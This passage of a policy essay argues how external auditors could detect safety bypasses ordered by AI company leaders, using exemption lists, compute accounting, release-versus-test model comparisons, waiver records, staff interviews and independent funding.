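AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read records of release decisions, interview staff, and check that the model they examined is the one the public uses. They should catch carelessness, cherry-picked test results and policies that staff ignore. They would miss "long-running concealment efforts", undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud, because the auditors assume their samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them.

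At AAL-3, several audit firms stay with the company for years and may look at anything. They review important decisions as the company makes them, including exceptions to safety rules. This should expose most concealment, though not an extremely sophisticated deception by several colluding parties. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company determined to cheat, and borrows from how arms treaties are verified. It uses several independent teams, unannounced inspections and hardware checks, and should find even fairly small hidden training runs.

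Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. That is a sensible starting point, given what was feasible. But a developer could meet both recommendations while its auditor still assumed its leaders were honest.

### Pilots since January 2026

Brundage founded a non-profit institute, AVERI, to promote such audits. He wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI planned some pilot audits to take the field "from 0 to 1" but did not aim to be the auditor itself.

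The most ambitious known pilot is at Anthropic. In September 2026 the company announced that it would work with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluators, who are outsiders placed inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists their tasks as assessing how the company operates, verifying that it keeps its safety commitments and finding its blind spots. In October the company began giving a team from METR such access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

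METR's six-person team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand cuts in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

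This is a pilot of one part of AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedded auditors as a low-tech way to monitor a developer continuously, similar to what American regulators already do at large banks and nuclear plants. AAL-3 also calls for authority to examine any system and for an oversight body that inspects the auditors. Giving auditors the same access as the risk team is generous, but it may not be enough to catch a bypass ordered by a leader, who may hide it from the risk team too, just as Sullivan kept the breach at Uber from the company's own lawyers.

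Other developers are further behind, at least in public. OpenAI had not published a plan for embedded evaluators by mid-October. In September it signed the White House accord, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. All six have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

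Each of the earlier failures suggests a procedure that an auditor could add to a fairly modest audit of an AI developer, without waiting for AAL-3 to become feasible.

### Every exemption, with a name beside it

To catch an exemption like Alameda's at FTX, the auditor should ask an AI developer for a list of every exemption from logging, safety filters and usage limits, whether it covers a customer, an employee or an internal model. Each entry should give the reason for the exemption, its expiry date, and who requested and approved it. The auditor can then look for people who approved exemptions that benefit them, and for exemptions still in place after the reason for them has ended.

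A random sample is very unlikely to catch a bypass that exempts a single account. If a developer has a million accounts and one is exempt from a control, a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. The auditor would have to check 950,000 accounts for a 95 per cent chance. A database query that reads every account's settings will find the exemption at once, if the records are complete.

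The query will find the exempt account if, and only if, the records include it, so the result now depends mainly on whether the records are complete. An auditor who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they are complete therefore has a 60 per cent chance of finding the exemption. Running the query again won't raise that chance, but better evidence that the records are complete will.

A change as small as disabling a safety feature can have large consequences, and it is hard to prove that nobody has made such a change. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and consider it one of the main obstacles to the higher levels.

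Financial auditors test whether a list is complete by starting from a different record. An auditor of an AI developer would pick requests that reached the company's servers and check that each one leads back to an account on the list, rather than pick accounts from the list and check their settings. The auditor should also check that the billing and login systems contain the same accounts as the settings database. The auditor should search the source code too, because FTX's engineers had written part of Alameda's special treatment into the software.

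All this requires read-only access to the settings, the server records and the code. AAL-3 would include all of that access, and AAL-2 only some of it. No outside auditor is publicly known to have done such a search at an AI developer. Even a complete search would miss an exemption that exists only in people's behaviour, for example if a manager has told staff to ignore alerts about a certain customer.

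### Computing records from the supplier

Training or running a model uses chips whether or not anybody logs it, so computing records offer another test of completeness. They are also the closest equivalent to the bank confirmation that EY did not get. The auditor would ask the developer's cloud provider how much computing it supplied, and the provider would reply directly to the auditor. If the developer owns its data centres, the auditor could instead ask the chip maker and the electricity company what they supplied. The auditor would then compare the total with the developer's list of what it trained and ran. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting.

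In an invented example, the suppliers confirm 100 million chip-hours in a year, and the developer can explain 97 million. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so the missing three million hours come to about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the strictest duties in the American state laws begin, would take about 70 million chip-hours. The auditor can therefore rule out a hidden run of that size, but still has to ask what happened to the missing hours, because they would be more than enough to modify an existing model.

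The developer would only have to authorise its suppliers to answer the auditor, as a bank's customer authorises the bank, but this does not seem to be normal practice anywhere. METR could not verify the figures Anthropic gave it in 2025, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take such claims largely on trust, because compute accounting is technically hard. A compute total also doesn't show what the chips were doing. Researchers are working on "proof of training", which would let a company show that a particular computation produced a particular model, but it is not ready for the largest models.

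### The tested model and the released one

Researchers tested Volkswagen's cars both in the laboratory and on the road. An AI auditor can make a similar comparison by putting the same questions to the version of a model that the company supplied for testing and to the version that the public gets.

A model's answers vary, so the auditor has to compare refusal rates. Suppose the test version refused 95 per cent of a large set of dangerous requests. The auditor later sends 400 similar requests through ordinary accounts, and the public version refuses 340, or 85 per cent. Chance alone would rarely change the rate by more than about two points, so something has changed. The explanation may be innocent, so the auditor should look for a recorded and approved change that accounts for the difference.

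These checks should be unannounced and should continue after release. For a public product they need hardly any access, which makes them the cheapest of the procedures here. But a developer's terms of use may forbid such testing, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for people who do it in good faith. Early tools such as stampr-AI monitor changes in a model's "fingerprint", the statistical pattern of its answers. Researchers have barely studied whether these tools would reveal a new system prompt or a weaker filter.

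Testing from outside cannot reach models that only employees use, or special versions for customers such as an army. An auditor may find the main product well controlled and overlook a riskier system elsewhere in the company, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. The internal models are probably the more important ones to check for a bypass ordered by leaders.

### Waivers and side agreements

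An auditor has to look for bypasses in both official records and private ones. Enron's waivers were in the board's minutes, but Fastow's guarantees to his partnerships were on a private list.

To find waivers, the auditor needs the minutes of the board and the safety committee, the record of each release decision and every version of the safety policy. The old versions matter because a company can rewrite its policy instead of waiving it. The auditor should compare the rules in force when testing of a model began with those in force when it was released, and ask who wanted any change.

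To find side agreements, the auditor should write to large customers, investors and government agencies and ask whether the company has promised them anything outside their contracts, such as early access to a model or looser filters. Checking with the source is also useful inside the company. Murati says Altman told her that the lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. An auditor who heard such a claim could ask the lawyers, although the company might argue that their advice was confidential.

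This procedure needs no new technology, because AAL-2 already includes release checklists and decision records. At AAL-3 the auditor would see an exception while the company was still considering it, rather than a year later when the model is already in use. METR's team at Anthropic may be able to see some of these records, but no developer is publicly known to have had its waivers and side agreements audited. The procedure would miss an unwritten promise that both sides deny.

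### Asking the staff

Employees have exposed more large frauds than auditors have, so giving them a safe way to talk may do more to catch a bypass than any technical check. The auditor should choose whom to interview and hold the interviews without the company's managers present.

An auditor's choice of whom to interview greatly affects the chance of finding someone who knows about a bypass. Suppose that ten of a thousand employees know about one. Fifty random interviews have about a 40 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them. But if all ten belong to a group of 40 people who can change logs, filters and access to models, ten random interviews within that group have a 96 per cent chance. An employee who knows must also be willing to speak.

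Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers and, at AAL-4, a bounty for anyone who reveals computing that the company has not accounted for. The record of similar rewards in American healthcare gives the bounty some support.

Auditors already interview staff on a small scale, and METR's people inside Anthropic can now talk to staff every day. Legal protection for employees who speak up is uneven, and the Illinois law may not cover an employee who talks to the auditor. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a subtitle on independent verification and whistleblower protections, but it was only a discussion draft in June. Interviews will miss a bypass if the few people who know about it all stay loyal, or if AI agents carried it out.

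### Who hires and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as Enron did. Brundage and colleagues say the fee should never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

They list insurers, large business customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry as possible sources of funding for audits, but recommend none of them because there is little evidence on which works best. An insurer has a reason to pay for good audits because it loses money if it misjudges a risk, but its loss stops at the limit of the policy, so it has less reason to pay for detecting a catastrophe that would cost far more. A levy spent by a regulator seems better suited to catching a bypass ordered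 by leaders, and the regulator could also assign the auditor and decide when to replace it.

METR's arrangement comes closer to this than most. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic does not pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees and relies on funding from individuals, charities and government bodies. Critics still see possible conflicts of interest and want stronger government regulation. Their concerns are reasonable, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, which the company can presumably withdraw. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work.

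Financial auditing offers further safeguards, such as a waiting period before people move between the auditor and the company, and limits on selling the client other services. Another common rule flags any client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. That rule would be hard to copy because there are so few frontier developers.

### When the leaders are the subject

The White House accord calls for an independent committee of each company's board to receive the external auditor's reports and make sure the problems get fixed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This should work well if the head of engineering is under suspicion, and it might work for a chief executive if the committee really is independent. It would not have worked at Enron, where the directors had approved the waivers themselves.

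The auditor therefore needs someone outside the company to report to. In financial audits of listed American companies, that is the SEC. If the auditor reports to the board that management has failed to deal with a serious illegal act, the board has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board does not, the auditor must. Nothing comparable exists for AI safety audits. AAL-3 would come close, because an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports.

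Brundage and colleagues also want the board and relevant executives to see the full report, and want the company to be able to correct factual errors before publication. That is usually fair to the company. But an auditor who suspects an executive should be able to show the evidence to the committee or the regulator first.

### If the company refuses

In a financial audit, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence on something important must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues would apply similar logic to AI. If a developer withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company (an "adverse inference"). An independent arbitrator would settle disputes about what the auditor needs.

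If a developer won't show the auditor its list of exempt accounts, the auditor must not write that it found no improper exemptions. It should tell the board committee, and state in the published report, what it asked for, who refused and why. Andersen apparently did neither when WorldCom denied it access to the general ledger.

An auditor's refusal to sign also has to hurt the company. Wirecard collapsed within days of EY refusing to sign its accounts, and Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests when regulators withheld approval for its 2016 models. An AI developer can generally release a model in the United States without an auditor's signature, so a bad report would do less damage. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before they buy AI for uses such as health and defence. This would give the signature some commercial value, but only for developers that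 want those contracts.

### Cost and secrecy

Cost is a weak objection to deeper audits of the largest developers. If an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered by the strictest state rules, and much less for the leading ones. Such estimates may be too low, since Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, but that money is for building up a whole field. Cost is a better argument for exempting start-ups, some of which might drop a product rather than pay for even an AAL-1 audit.

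Secrecy is a more serious problem. Thieves have already stolen research from at least two frontier developers, and every auditor with deep access is another possible source of leaks. The usual precautions are to run background checks, have auditors work on the company's premises and devices, and divide sensitive information among several auditors. But a company that supplies an auditor's laptop may be able to see what the auditor is looking at, so the two sides would have to agree on limits to that monitoring.

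Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually help, because they let a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data. They still take too much computing to be practical for large systems. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried a different method of confidential testing, but so far only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

Most of the procedures above don't require access to the developer's most valuable secrets. An auditor can read a list of exemptions, a waiver or a computing bill without access to the trained model. Fear of theft is a reason to be careful with full AAL-3 access, but not a good reason to withhold the list of exempt accounts.

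### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the organisations dedicated to testing frontier AI for safety had only a few hundred full-time staff between them, and that METR had between 21 and 50. METR would need 36 people to put six in each of the six companies that signed the accord. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, also concludes that the state needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

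More auditors won't be enough if their methods are out of date. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

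This shortage affects tests of what a model can do more than checks on what its owners have done. Comparing two lists, reading minutes and writing to suppliers are ordinary auditing skills, and accounting firms have plenty of people with them. These auditors would need to work with engineers who can tell them which settings matter. Prager Metis's audits of FTX show the danger of using a team in which nobody understands the client's business.

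### False reassurance

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord does not define who may audit an AI developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and customers might mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter standards, but the criticism is right, as PwC's favourable report on Facebook's privacy controls showed.

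Clearer reports would reduce the danger. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its assurance level, what the auditors left out and any access they did not get. They also want its conclusions to lapse when the system changes enough to invalidate them. An AAL-1 report should state plainly that the auditors did not test whether the company's leaders were deceiving them, even though some readers will ignore the warning.

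### No bank to write to

The lack of an outside record-keeper like a bank is harder to overcome. A bank keeps its own record of a customer's balance because it owes the customer the money, and regulators check its record-keeping. A cloud provider has a similar reason to record how much computing it sold, though some of the largest providers also own stakes in the developers they supply. But only the developer has a record of whether a safety filter was running on a given day or who used an internal model, and its leaders control the systems that keep those records.

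Governments or auditors could create a partial substitute by having each developer send an outside custodian a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs and settings every day. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anybody alters the records, and it reveals nothing about their contents. An auditor could later check the logs against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed them since. The fingerprint would not prove that the logs were complete when the company sent it, so the auditor would still need the computing bills and an employee willing to talk.
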